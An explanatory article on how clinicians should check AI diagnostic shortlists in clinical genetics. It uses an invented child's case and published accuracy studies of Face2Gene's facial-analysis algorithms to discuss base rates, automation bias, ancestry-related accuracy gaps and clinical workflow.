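# Clinician oversight of AI diagnostic suggestions in genetics

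## How a genetic diagnosis is made and where software enters

Clinical genetics is the branch of medicine that diagnoses conditions caused by changes in a person's DNA and advises patients and relatives about them. Most of these conditions are rare, but there are thousands of them, and no physician knows them all. Software can now take a patient's photograph, list of symptoms or genome and return a syndrome shortlist, which is a ranked list of conditions or genes that might explain the patient's problems. The first entry is called the top match. Clinician oversight means that a physician checks the shortlist against everything else in the case and decides how far to follow it. An override is a physician's decision to reject, reorder or set aside the shortlist because of other evidence.

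Demand for AI diagnostic tools comes from a shortage of geneticists, which Duong and Solomon (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*. Patients often wait years for a diagnosis, and *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) puts the average wait in high-income countries at between 4 and 19 years. The tools learn from past patients, but many conditions are rare and the patients who have them are drawn unevenly from the world's populations, so performance varies from one group of patients to another.

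### One child, from first visit to diagnosis

Lena, an invented patient, is three years old. She walks unsteadily, can say four words and laughs a great deal. Her paediatrician records global developmental delay, which means that a child under five is missing expected milestones in several areas. Global developmental delay and intellectual disability, the corresponding diagnosis from the age of five, together affect an estimated 1% to 3% of people, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics clinical report *Genetic Evaluation of the Child With Intellectual Disability or Global Developmental Delay* (Rodan, Stoler and colleagues, 2025). Both can result from infection before birth, injury at birth and many other events. Genetic disorders account for up to half of the cases in which doctors find a cause.

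The paediatrician first takes a history, asking how Lena gained her skills and whether she has lost any, because loss of skills calls for urgent referral. Unusual details can also suggest a diagnosis. Lena refuses to get out of the bath, and a fascination with water occurs in Angelman syndrome, a disorder of a region of chromosome 15 where the brain uses only the mother's copy of a key gene. An unusual body odour can point to a metabolic disease.

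The clinician next draws a family tree covering three generations. Ciancia, Madeo and colleagues (2024), in *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, advise asking about marriages between relatives, intellectual disability, early unexplained deaths and repeated miscarriages. Three or more miscarriages may mean that a parent carries a rearranged chromosome. Early menopause or tremor in the family may suggest fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Nobody in Lena's family has had anything similar, but she could still have a genetic disease. A recessive disease, which needs a damaged copy of the gene from each parent, often appears in a family with no history of it, and so does a disease caused by a de novo change, one that is new in the child.

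The clinician then compares height, weight and head circumference with standard curves and examines muscle tone, skin, heart, face and hands. Lena has low muscle tone and a wide mouth, and her head has grown along its expected curve. These features, together with her symptoms, development and laboratory findings, make up her phenotype. An experienced geneticist can sometimes name a syndrome from the overall look of a face, called the facial gestalt. But Ciancia and colleagues warn that facial features may be subtle, may be clearer at some ages than at others, and may be harmless when only a few occur in isolation. History and examination identify the cause in at most 17% to 34% of children with delay, according to figures in Rodan and colleagues.

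At this point, software can make its first suggestion from a photograph. Face2Gene, a widely used program, ranks syndromes by their resemblance to the patient's face. Suppose its top match for Lena is Angelman syndrome. Her laughter, attraction to water and unsteady walk all fit, but her head size does not, because head growth usually falls behind in Angelman syndrome. Rodan and colleagues write that the clinical usefulness of facial programs remains to be seen.

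A second suggestion can come from coded features. The paediatrician, or a program that reads clinical notes, translates the findings into HPO terms, which are standard codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Microcephaly (a small head), for instance, is HP:0000252. A ranking program compares Lena's codes with the features on record for each known disease and sorts the diseases by how closely they match. The ranking depends on which findings are coded. If the paediatrician already has Angelman syndrome in mind, codes the laughter and leaves out a finding that points to another disease, Angelman syndrome ranks higher.

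The choice of test depends on the suspected diagnosis. Angelman syndrome can usually be detected from methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that standard exome sequencing does not measure, so the paediatrician orders a methylation test. A normal result makes the syndrome much less likely, though the test misses a minority of cases. Lena's result is normal. When no other specific diagnosis is suspected, Rodan and colleagues recommend a broad search. This can be exome sequencing, which covers the protein-coding parts of the genes, together with a chromosome microarray, which detects missing or extra stretches of chromosome. It can also be whole-genome sequencing. A microarray finds the cause in 15% to 20% of children with developmental delay, exome sequencing in 28% to 43%, and genome sequencing in somewhat more. Fragile X syndrome needs a separate test.

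A typical human genome differs from the reference sequence at 4.1 to 5 million sites, and most of those differences are harmless. A 2019 review, *Recent developments in genetic/genomic medicine*, points out that any particular one is therefore extremely unlikely to explain a rare disease. To narrow them down, laboratories identify the variants, annotate each with information from databases and prediction programs, rank them, and interpret the few at the top. Software makes its third suggestion at the ranking step, this time from sequence data combined with the patient's features. Rodan and colleagues stress that the laboratory's interpretation depends heavily on the phenotype the physician supplies. While the laboratory is at work, Lena has her first seizure. Unless somebody tells the laboratory, the ranking will be based on an outdated description of her.

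Lena's insurer has paid for her exome but not for her parents'. The first gene on her shortlist is an epilepsy gene in which she has a variant. The second is *GAMT*, in which she has two variants. The body needs *GAMT* to make creatine, which helps supply the brain with energy.

### From variant to diagnosis

Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic, under the ACMG/AMP criteria, the profession's rules for weighing evidence about a variant. The middle class is the variant of uncertain significance (VUS), a DNA change for which the evidence does not show whether it causes disease. A VUS may have anything from a 10% to a 90% probability of being causal, according to Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. Roughly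 a third of reports from multigene panels contain a VUS. Of the VUS that laboratories later reclassify, 75% to 95% move towards benign. A VUS in a gene that fits the patient well should be more likely than average to move towards pathogenic, but the overall pattern is a good reason to look for more evidence before naming a disease.

Lena's epilepsy-gene variant is a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). In *GAMT* she has one variant that laboratories already class as pathogenic and one VUS. Tests of her parents show that her healthy father carries the epilepsy-gene variant, which makes it less likely to be the cause, and that she inherited one *GAMT* variant from each parent, the pattern a recessive disease requires. The paediatrician then orders a blood test for guanidinoacetate, a substance that builds up when *GAMT* fails, and the level is high. The physician moves *GAMT* to the top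 of the list, and Lena is diagnosed with a treatable creatine deficiency syndrome.

Clinical review changes real reports too. Mak, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *Exome sequencing for paediatric-onset diseases*, studied 104 patients in Hong Kong, 81 of whom had sequencing without their parents. A geneticist's review of the laboratory reports led to a fuller assessment in 16 cases. A urine test helped turn one doubtful variant into a firm diagnosis. Café au lait spots, flat brown marks on the skin, led to a second genetic finding in a girl whose main features already had an explanation. The geneticist downgraded the suspected cause in five patients, including one that had looked definitive on the laboratory data. These counts show how often review changes an answer, but they show that the new answer was right only where a further test supported the change, as the urine test did. The work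 is also slow, and 27 of the 104 reports took more than three hours each.

The last step is the conversation with the parents. The diagnosis of creatine deficiency gives them a treatment and an estimate of recurrence risk. Because this form is recessive, each further child has a one-in-four chance of having it. Without the blood test, the physician would have had to explain a less certain result. Simons Searchlight's *Family Guide Understanding Genetic and Clinical Diagnoses* (2025) states that a VUS is not a genetic diagnosis and that more information sometimes fails to resolve the uncertainty. If the physician had found nothing convincing, the case would have stayed open for reanalysis, a new look at the stored data after knowledge has advanced. Rodan and colleagues suggest repeating this every one to two years, with an updated phenotype each time.

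### Why a good shortlist can have a bad top match

Developers often report a program's performance as top-k accuracy, the share of test cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries on the program's list. Some papers call it Recall@k. The choice of k matters a great deal, because a correct diagnosis ranked fifth counts as a success in top-5 accuracy but not in top-1.

| Patient | Rank of the correct diagnosis | In the top 1 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
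|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 6 | no | no | yes |
| E | 9 | no | no | yes |
| Accuracy | | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The program's top-10 accuracy is perfect, meaning the correct diagnosis is always among its ten highest-ranked matches, but the top match is wrong for four patients out of five. Top-10 accuracy shows how useful the program is for reminding clinicians of conditions to consider, but it gives them no reason to believe the top match.

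The denominator is also a problem because it includes only cases with a known genetic diagnosis. If we add five children whose delay comes from infection or birth injury, a program that always returns ten syndromes will return ten for each of them too. The right answer is then on the list for five of the ten children, and at the top for one.

### Two biases and four outcomes

Anchoring is holding to the first diagnosis considered and adjusting too little when other evidence arrives. It can happen without software, for example when a colleague remarks that Lena looks like a child with Angelman syndrome. The paediatrician may then take her later seizure as confirmation, although seizures also occur in creatine deficiency, and may give little weight to her normal head growth.

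Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. It differs from anchoring, which depends on which idea came first rather than on whether a machine produced it. A paediatrician who initially suspects metabolic disease but drops the idea when a program ranks Angelman syndrome highest shows automation bias without anchoring. When the shortlist is the first thing the physician sees, both biases favour the program's answer, and an observer can hardly tell them apart. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Writing down one's own diagnosis before opening the list may protect against anchoring on the program's answer, but it can also anchor physicians to their own.

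A 2026 paper, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two kinds of error from automation bias. In commission errors, clinicians follow wrong advice despite contrary information. In omission errors, they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. For example, creatine deficiency has no characteristic facial features, so a shortlist based on facial analysis is unlikely to prompt anyone to test for it. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes as ignoring or rejecting AI advice even when it is correct.

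A suggestion is right or wrong, and the physician accepts or rejects it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a name for each of the four outcomes, and these names apply to Lena as follows.

| Suggestion | Response | Name | Result for Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatine deficiency (right) | Accept | Correct adherence | Blood test, then treatment |
| Angelman syndrome (wrong) | Accept | Detrimental adherence | Her real disease goes untreated |
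| Creatine deficiency (right) | Reject | Detrimental overriding | Her real disease goes untreated |
| Angelman syndrome (wrong) | Reject | Corrective overriding | The search continues |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A physician who rejected every suggestion would never over-rely, but would also reject every correct one. Physicians need to distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, an ability that is hard to measure. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that when a person and a program agree from the outset, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the program. Their experiment therefore recorded each participant's answer before and after the advice.

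Agreement between two pieces of software advice can also mislead. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI help. Some participants saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two visibly agreed, people followed the overall advice more, although the experimenters had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. This result may not apply to physicians, and agreement between facial and genomic analyses can be real evidence. But that agreement is much weaker evidence if the physician chose the HPO terms with the facial match already in mind.

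### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Inborn errors of metabolism, the group that includes Lena's disease, are the largest treatable cause of intellectual disability. Rodan and colleagues cite a review that counted 81 treatable ones, 50 of which routine blood and urine tests can detect. Early treatment can improve the outcome, so a wrong diagnosis can harm the patient by delaying it.

A wrong diagnosis also brings care the patient does not need. In the Hong Kong study, Mak and colleagues report that 23 of the 43 diagnoses led to advice on surveillance for complications. A child with the wrong diagnosis would be checked for the wrong complications. The harm can be greater in inherited heart-rhythm disorders. According to *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* (2024), healthy people whose results are misread can lose insurance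 or job prospects, and doctors may even implant a defibrillator.

Parents rely on the diagnosis when deciding whether to have more children. Angelman syndrome most often arises from a new deletion, in which case the risk for a brother or sister is below 1%, but for Lena's disease the risk is 25%. If her parents have two more children because they were wrongly told she has Angelman syndrome, the chance that at least one has Lena's disease is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, even though the parents believe the risk is negligible.

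False reassurance and false alarm can both affect relatives as well. *Genetic tests as prophecy* (2025) describes how a falsely reassuring result in von Hippel-Lindau syndrome, an inherited tendency to tumours, may keep a person out of surveillance until surgery comes too late. False alarm also causes harm. A 2018 review, *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, reports a small study of 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance. Of these, 77% interpreted the result as pathogenic, although they could recall that it was uninformative, and half of that group had risk-reducing surgery within a year.

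A wrong diagnosis can also end the search for the correct one, because reanalysis is for unsolved cases and a child's case is considered solved once a diagnosis is on file.

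## Face2Gene: a shortlist from a photograph

The wrong suggestion in Lena's case was based on a photograph, which is the cheapest evidence in genetics and often the first available. FDNA, which makes Face2Gene, reports that more than 10,000 medical centres in over 130 countries use its technology. Face2Gene ranks syndromes with two algorithms. DeepGestalt compares a face with a fixed set of syndromes, and GestaltMatcher looks for individual diagnosed patients with a similar face.

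### How DeepGestalt ranks syndromes

*DeepGestalt* (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, 2018) describes the original procedure. Five of its eleven authors were FDNA employees. The program finds the face in the photograph and marks 130 landmarks on it. It uses the landmarks to align the face to a standard position, then cuts out several regions, including the eyes, the nose, the upper half and the whole face. It shrinks each region to a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels and passes it to its own neural network.

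Photographs of people with rare diseases are scarce, so the developers first trained the networks to tell ordinary people apart, using 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. They then trained the networks to tell 216 syndromes apart, using 26,190 photographs of patients.

Each network ends with a softmax function, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. If z_i is the raw output for syndrome i, its score is e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where the sum runs over every syndrome in the model. The program averages the scores from all the regions and sorts the syndromes from highest to lowest. The correct syndrome was in the top five for 83.7% of test photographs when the program averaged all the regions, up from 77.5% when it used the whole face alone.

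The sum in that formula includes only syndromes, with no entry for "unaffected" or "some other disease". A healthy child's face therefore also produces a ranked list, with the whole score divided among syndromes.

Gurovich and colleagues tested the program on 502 photographs of patients from Face2Gene's own users. Top-1 accuracy was 60.0% and top-10 accuracy was 91.0%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but developers and clinicians still repeat the 91%, which depends on how the developers chose the photographs. Every patient had one of the 216 syndromes in the model, and the developers had removed low-resolution images and those without a frontal face. If three in ten of a clinic's patients had a disease outside the model, the same program's top-10 accuracy across the whole clinic would be 0.7 × 91%, or about 64%.

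### How GestaltMatcher matches a face to other patients

DeepGestalt needs photographs of about seven patients to include a syndrome, and many genetic diseases have fewer. GestaltMatcher avoids this requirement by leaving out the final classification step. It uses the rest of the network to convert a face into a long list of numbers, which it treats as the coordinates of a point in what its developers call the Clinical Face Phenotype Space. Faces that share syndromic features should be close together in this space.

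The program ranks syndromes for a new patient by measuring the distance from that patient's point to every photograph in a gallery of diagnosed patients. The distance between two faces, represented by lists of numbers u and v, is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Each syndrome takes the rank of its nearest photograph. *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval* (Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the five nearest photographs belong to patients with syndromes A, B, B, C and B, so the shortlist is A, B, C.

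The developers can therefore add a newly described disease with a single photograph and no retraining. But one look-alike in the gallery can put a syndrome at the top of the list. In the example, syndrome B accounts for three of the five nearest faces and still comes second. Syndromes with many photographs in the gallery also have an advantage, because one of their photographs is more likely to lie near the patient's by chance.

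Hustinx and colleagues reduced both problems without changing the network. They averaged each patient's photographs into one point and calculated an average point for each syndrome. They then ranked syndromes by a score that gave 75% weight to the distance to the syndrome's average and 25% to the distance to its nearest single photograph. Their results, from a gallery covering 710 disorders, are the most recent for GestaltMatcher.

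| Patients tested | Top-1 accuracy, older method | Top-1 accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Disorders used in training | 38.5% | 48.8% |
| Disorders not used in training | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| Several photographs, disorders used in training | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| Several photographs, disorders not used in training | 18.5% | 26.7% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 60% from 2018, because the newer test has more than three times as many disorders to choose from and gives each disorder equal weight, so a disease with one test patient counts as much as a disease with twenty. Even so, the top match is wrong about half the time for disorders in the training set and about three times in four for the others. Among patients whose disorder was in the training set, the new method moved the correct diagnosis up the list for 33.1% and down for 10.9%.

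Accuracy also varies widely among the hundreds of disorders included in the average. According to the GestaltMatcher team's user guidance, top-1 accuracy is well above 90% for syndromes with a very characteristic face, such as Kabuki syndrome, and around 50% for some syndromes with a less consistent one. A physician who sees Kabuki syndrome at the top of the list therefore has more reason to take it seriously than the average suggests.

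A physician without access to Face2Gene might show the photograph to a general-purpose model instead. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, asking each for 50 diagnoses per face. For the better-represented diseases, the correct diagnosis was among the 50 in 14% to 18% of cases, compared with 12% for a fixed list of 50 diseases drawn at random. For the rarest diseases, the models scored about 1% and the random list 8%. When the researchers substituted another patient's photograph, accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point at most, so the lists depended very little on the patient's face. The models were small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning mode, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

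### What a similarity score means

Face2Gene shows a gestalt score beside each DeepGestalt suggestion. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* explains that a higher score reflects greater similarity in facial shape to a particular disorder. Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, warn that users might mistake the score for the probability that the suggestion is correct. To estimate that probability, a physician also needs to know how often unaffected people receive the same suggestion and how common the disorder is among patients whose photographs are analysed.

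For years, the published tests included almost no people without a syndrome. For *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020) collected 323 photographs of patients, 19 for each of 17 syndromes, and matched each one by age, sex and ethnicity to a photograph of a person without a syndrome. DeepGestalt listed the correct syndrome in its top ten for 91% of the patients, the same figure that its developers had reported.

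Face2Gene also suggested syndromes for the unaffected people, some far more often than others. Fragile X syndrome was among the 30 suggestions for 82% of these people. Klinefelter, Rett and Angelman syndromes each appeared for more than three quarters. Treacher Collins syndrome, which alters the cheekbones, jaw and ears, appeared very rarely.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding multiplies a patient's odds of having a disease. Here it equals the share of affected people who get the suggestion divided by the share of unaffected people who get it. Fragile X syndrome was on the list for all 19 patients who had it and for 82% of those who didn't, so its ratio is 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Odds of 1 to 99 would rise only to 1.2 to 99, so the presence of fragile X somewhere on the list is almost no evidence that the patient has it. Treacher Collins syndrome was also on the list for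 all 19 patients who had it, but hardly ever for anyone else, so its presence deserves attention.

The top score helps somewhat to distinguish patients from unaffected people. It averaged 0.47 in patients and 0.27 in unaffected people, but the ranges overlapped widely. If we pick one patient and one unaffected person at random, the patient has the higher top score about 72% of the time (a measure called the AUROC), compared with 50% by chance. Pantel and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the whole pattern of 30 scores, which raised the figure to 89%. At the chosen cut-off, the classifier flagged 75.5% of the patients and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the unaffected people.

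Reiter and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer software and 4,796 photographs, including the same 323 of unaffected people. They averaged the results by syndrome.

| | DeepGestalt | GestaltMatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Different syndromes suggested | 340 | 1,128 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 56% | 43% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 79% | 67% |
| Top-30 accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| Patient scores higher than unaffected person | 73% | 55% |

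GestaltMatcher's scores barely separated patients from unaffected people. That is understandable, since every face has a nearest neighbour in the gallery, but it means a physician can't use a high score as a sign that a child has a syndrome at all.

The most frequent false suggestion from both programs was Angelman syndrome, which was among the top 30 for 83% of unaffected people with DeepGestalt and 84% with GestaltMatcher. In the 2018 paper, Gurovich and colleagues had tested a version of DeepGestalt trained to separate Angelman syndrome from other syndromes. On 25 photographs, it identified 8 of the 10 patients with Angelman syndrome and raised no false alarms among the other 15. Twenty specialists had earlier identified 60% of patients with the syndrome and correctly ruled it out in 78% of those without it. The program's results are compatible because the special version answered one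 yes-or-no question about people who all had a syndrome, whereas a clinic's shortlist has 30 places to fill for anyone who is photographed.

Face2Gene now has a third algorithm, D-Score, which assesses whether a face is unusual enough to suggest a syndrome. In the test by Reiter and colleagues, it gave the patient the higher score 86% of the time. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* describes a recent version with a cut-off of 0.75 and notes that the developers trained it only for use on children.

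### The chance that a top match is right: a hypothetical calculation

The same program can deserve very different amounts of trust in two clinics. Suppose it analyses photographs of 10,000 children in a genetics clinic and 10,000 in general paediatrics, and that 40% of the first group and 1% of the second (invented figures) have a syndrome it covers. The physician looks at the shortlist only if a classifier like that of Pantel and colleagues flags the face, which happens for 75.5% of affected children and 13.6% of the others. Suppose also that the top match is right for 60% of the flagged children who have a syndrome, close to the 58% that Reiter and colleagues measured for DeepGestalt on the same 17 syndromes.

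| | Genetics clinic | General paediatrics |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a covered syndrome | 4,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 3,020 | 76 |
| Of these, top match right | 1,812 | 45 |
| Other children, wrongly flagged | 816 | 1,346 |
| All flagged children | 3,836 | 1,422 |
| Chance that a flagged child's top match is right | 47% | 3% |

The chance is b·s·t / (b·s + (1 − b)·f), where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and t the share of correct top matches among flagged children with a syndrome. Only b differs between the columns. General paediatrics sees so many unaffected children that, even at a modest false-positive rate, the false positives far outnumber the 45 correct answers.

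Without the classifier, the physician would read a shortlist for every child, and the top match would be right for 24% of children in the genetics clinic and 0.6% in general paediatrics. The classifier's flag therefore helps a great deal, but it misses about a quarter of the affected children.

The 47% is probably too high. Pantel and colleagues chose their unaffected people partly because physicians saw nothing syndromic in their faces. Many children in a genetics clinic who don't have a covered syndrome were referred because they look unusual, and the false-positive rate among them could be well above 13.6%. The 3%, on the other hand, applies when the physician knows nothing else about the child. Even in general paediatrics, a child with delayed speech, seizures and a heart defect is much more likely to have a syndrome before the photograph is analysed.

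A physician can still consider a suggested syndrome that has a 3% chance of being the right diagnosis. That chance may well justify a cheap test if the disease is treatable, but it doesn't justify telling the parents that their child has the syndrome.

### Ancestry, age, expression and the quality of the photograph

All the figures so far are averages over a test set of mostly European ancestry, and accuracy can vary greatly with ancestry. In an early comparison of children with Down syndrome, Face2Gene recognised the condition in 80% of the European children but only 36.8% of the Congolese children. The researchers then had the software trained on photographs of African people with and without Down syndrome, and the rate in African children rose to 94.7%. The 36.8% and 94.7% figures would fit a group as small as 19 (7 of 19, then 18 of 19), and recognising one syndrome is much easier than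 choosing among hundreds. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the training photographs caused the original problem and that developers can correct it.

Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, examined the question on a larger scale, using 10,980 photographs. Of the patients, 67% had European ancestry, 19% Asian and 7% African. On the six disorders found in both European and African patients, GestaltMatcher's top-1 accuracy was 17 percentage points higher for the European patients. The gap between European and Asian patients, on the disorders they shared, was 7 points. Across all disorders, top-1 accuracy was higher for African patients (62%) than for Europeans (55%), but that comparison is unfair because the European patients had many more disorders, including some of the hardest.

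Lesmann and colleagues then compared two ways of enlarging the training set. Top-1 accuracy averaged over the ancestral groups was 49.7% when they added more European patients and 66.9% when they added patients of other ancestries instead. With the second approach, accuracy for Europeans fell by only about 4 points. Adding non-European patients to the gallery, without any retraining, also improved accuracy for those groups and did not reduce it for Europeans.

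Not every test shows a gap. In the study by Pantel and colleagues, the correct syndrome was in the top ten for 90% of White patients and 97% of the others, although the second group had only 51 of the 323 patients. The gap may also depend on the syndrome. *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases* reports Face2Gene results from Colombia, where many people have mixed Amerindian, African and European ancestry. Accuracy was 100% for Down syndrome. For Noonan syndrome it was 66.7%, compared with 100% in a European group. For neurofibromatosis type 1 it was below 10%, as expected, because the patients' faces hardly differed from those of unaffected Colombians. But accuracy was also below 10% for Morquio syndrome, where faces differed most of the four conditions, so a distinctive face is evidently not enough for the program to succeed.

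A physician's own judgment of a face can also be biased. Lesmann and colleagues point to evidence that European clinicians can fail to see unusual features in people of African ancestry. Upward-slanting eyes are common in healthy Asian people, but a clinician elsewhere might record them as a sign of disease. In the Congolese study, African and European raters agreed only moderately better than chance about which faces looked unusual. When the program's suggestion for an African child conflicts with the judgment of a physician from another population, either may be wrong, and a laboratory test is a better way to resolve the conflict than examining the face again.

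Age affects the shortlist because faces change as children grow. In the test by Lesmann and colleagues, GestaltMatcher did worst on infants under one year. Pascolini, Calvani and Grammatico (2022), in *First Italian experience using the automated craniofacial gestalt analysis*, followed some children over time. For one child with a missing piece of chromosome 9, the correct diagnosis was in the top ten at age nine but absent from the list at twelve. For another with an inherited form of microcephaly (small head size), it was in the top ten at three months and ranked first at four years. The study included only 19 children, so these cases can't establish how often rankings change, but they show that the correct diagnosis can rise or fall between visits and that an earlier list may be out of date.

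Facial expression has a smaller effect. In *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI*, Patel, Othman and colleagues (2024) trained their own classifier, not Face2Gene, on about 3,500 photographs. Medical texts often describe people with Williams and Angelman syndromes as cheerful, and the classifier gave the correct syndrome a lower probability when they were not smiling. The researchers found no such effect for Noonan syndrome or 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. A frightened child in the consulting room may therefore be harder to match than the same child at home. A broad smile could plausibly bias the suggestions for a child like Lena towards Angelman syndrome, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

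The effect of poor photographs is harder to judge because researchers mostly exclude them. Pascolini and colleagues left out images unsuitable for the software, and Pantel and colleagues accepted only frontal faces with both eyes visible and nothing but glasses covering the face. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover blurred pictures or turned heads. Extra photographs can help make up for a poor one, and parents usually have dozens on their phones. Hustinx and colleagues found that adding photographs of the same patient improved the ranking, and that the second photograph brought the largest gain for disorders in the training set.

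### When to set the photograph aside

A patient's face can closely match a syndrome the patient doesn't have, so stronger evidence should override a facial match. The clearest example is a specific test for the suggested syndrome, such as the normal methylation result that outweighed Lena's facial match with Angelman syndrome. An examination finding such as normal head growth is weaker evidence than a test, but it may still outweigh a suggestion that the software also makes for four in five people without the syndrome.

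Face2Gene's two algorithms tend to make the same mistakes. Reiter and colleagues compared how often each algorithm falsely suggested each syndrome and found a correlation of 0.91. A physician who sees Angelman syndrome on both algorithms' lists has therefore learned little more than from one list.

Physicians also have to interpret the absence of a diagnosis from the list. Only around 30% to 40% of genetic disorders cause recognisable facial features, according to Hustinx and colleagues, and the software can't return a syndrome that its developers haven't included. So if a disease like Lena's is missing from a facial shortlist, that is no evidence against it. A patient may also lack the facial pattern known for their disease. Pascolini and colleagues describe a girl with Kleefstra syndrome whose features were atypical, perhaps because her deletion also removed neighbouring genes, and a patient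 with Hartsfield syndrome who lacked the usual cleft lip and palate. The software didn't suggest the correct diagnosis for either patient.

Ultra-rare diseases present a milder version of the same problem. *Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG* describes four people with an extremely rare disorder caused by changes in the gene *PIGQ*. The researchers placed their photographs among 7,459 others and looked for each one's nearest neighbours. No *PIGQ* patient's photograph had another *PIGQ* patient among its 30 nearest, and the best match ranked 43rd. But the disorders that appeared most often near the top belonged to the same clinical group as PIGQ-CDG, so a physician who discarded the list entirely would have lost a useful clue.

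The top match can be correct even when it doesn't explain every finding, because some patients have two genetic diseases. Their faces may blend the features of both. Hustinx and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume one diagnosis per patient, so the tests don't measure how GestaltMatcher performs on such faces. When a suggested syndrome explains a child's face and heart defect but not the child's deafness, the physician should look both for a second cause and for a single diagnosis that explains all three.

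An unfamiliar name and a low score are common but poor reasons for rejecting a suggestion. Reiter and colleagues see GestaltMatcher's main use as suggesting rare diagnoses that the clinician doesn't know. In the study by Pantel and colleagues, some patients with a confirmed syndrome had a top score as low as 0.08. No unaffected person in that study scored above 0.85, so a physician needs a good reason to dismiss a match with a score of 0.95, preferably a test result. Scores that high are rare, however, and most decisions involve a wide range of scores that do little to confirm or rule out a diagnosis.

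### What FDNA tells clinicians and parents

FDNA describes Face2Gene as an informational tool for licensed professionals that does not provide a diagnosis, and it leaves the decision to the physician. It says clinicians must not base a decision on the tool alone and must validate every output through clinical evaluation and appropriate testing. In a separate account of its products, written partly for language models that answer questions about the company, FDNA states that suggesting or prioritising syndromes does not mean identifying the most likely diagnosis. It also states there that Face2Gene has no confirmed clearance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

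The evidence on unaffected faces supports this wording, but the wording is general. A warning to validate all outputs applies equally to Treacher Collins syndrome, which the software almost never suggests for unaffected people, and to fragile X syndrome, which it suggests for most of them. It would help physicians more to see, beside each suggestion, how often unaffected people of the same age receive it. Pantel and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure this.

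Face2Gene can also draft a letter of medical necessity, in which a physician explains to an insurer why a patient needs a genetic test. FDNA says the physician must review and edit the draft. That review matters because the letter may put a suggested diagnosis in the patient's record before anybody has tested it, and the next doctor may read the suggestion as a colleague's clinical opinion.

Parents can't use Face2Gene, but FDNA offers them a separate app, the Family Health Checker, which is free in the United States. A parent uploads a photograph of the child and answers questions about symptoms. The app gives guidance and results to share with the paediatrician, and it can connect the family directly with independent specialists. FDNA says the app does not diagnose conditions or replace a medical evaluation.

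The app brings photo analysis to the setting where the base rate is lowest. The rate will be higher than the 1% in the calculation above among children whose parents are worried about their development, but may be lower among those whose parents are merely curious. FDNA's account gives no false-positive rate for the app, so parents and paediatricians cannot work out how much a concerning result should worry them. Some health systems use the app to prepare families for a visit at which the clinician uses Face2Gene. If both products flag the same child, the paediatrician should not count the results as two independent findings, because both analyses come from one company and may use the same photograph.

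## How geneticists use the Face2Gene list in practice

A wrong top match does less harm when the geneticist has already examined the child than when they are still deciding what to look for. Researchers studying Face2Gene have paid little attention to this. For *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool* (2025), Wenderott, Krups and colleagues searched the literature and found 40 relevant studies, only one of which had asked clinicians about their experience with the program. They then interviewed 15 geneticists at university hospitals in six German cities. Ten used Face2Gene routinely, three used it occasionally, and two had tried it and stopped. The researchers also invited paediatricians, but only geneticists responded, so the interviews don't cover general paediatrics, where a top match is least likely to be right.

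### When they open the list

Only two of the 15 geneticists used Face2Gene during the consultation. Nine used it afterwards but before molecular testing, four ran it alongside testing and combined the two results in their report, and three sometimes used it after testing. The groups overlap because some geneticists switch between these routines.

When the list appears during the consultation, the physician can still question the family and look at the child's hands again. But the risk of anchoring is also greatest then. If Angelman syndrome appears on the list while Lena's mother is still talking, the paediatrician may ask about laughter and never get to the questions whose answers would suggest a metabolic disease.

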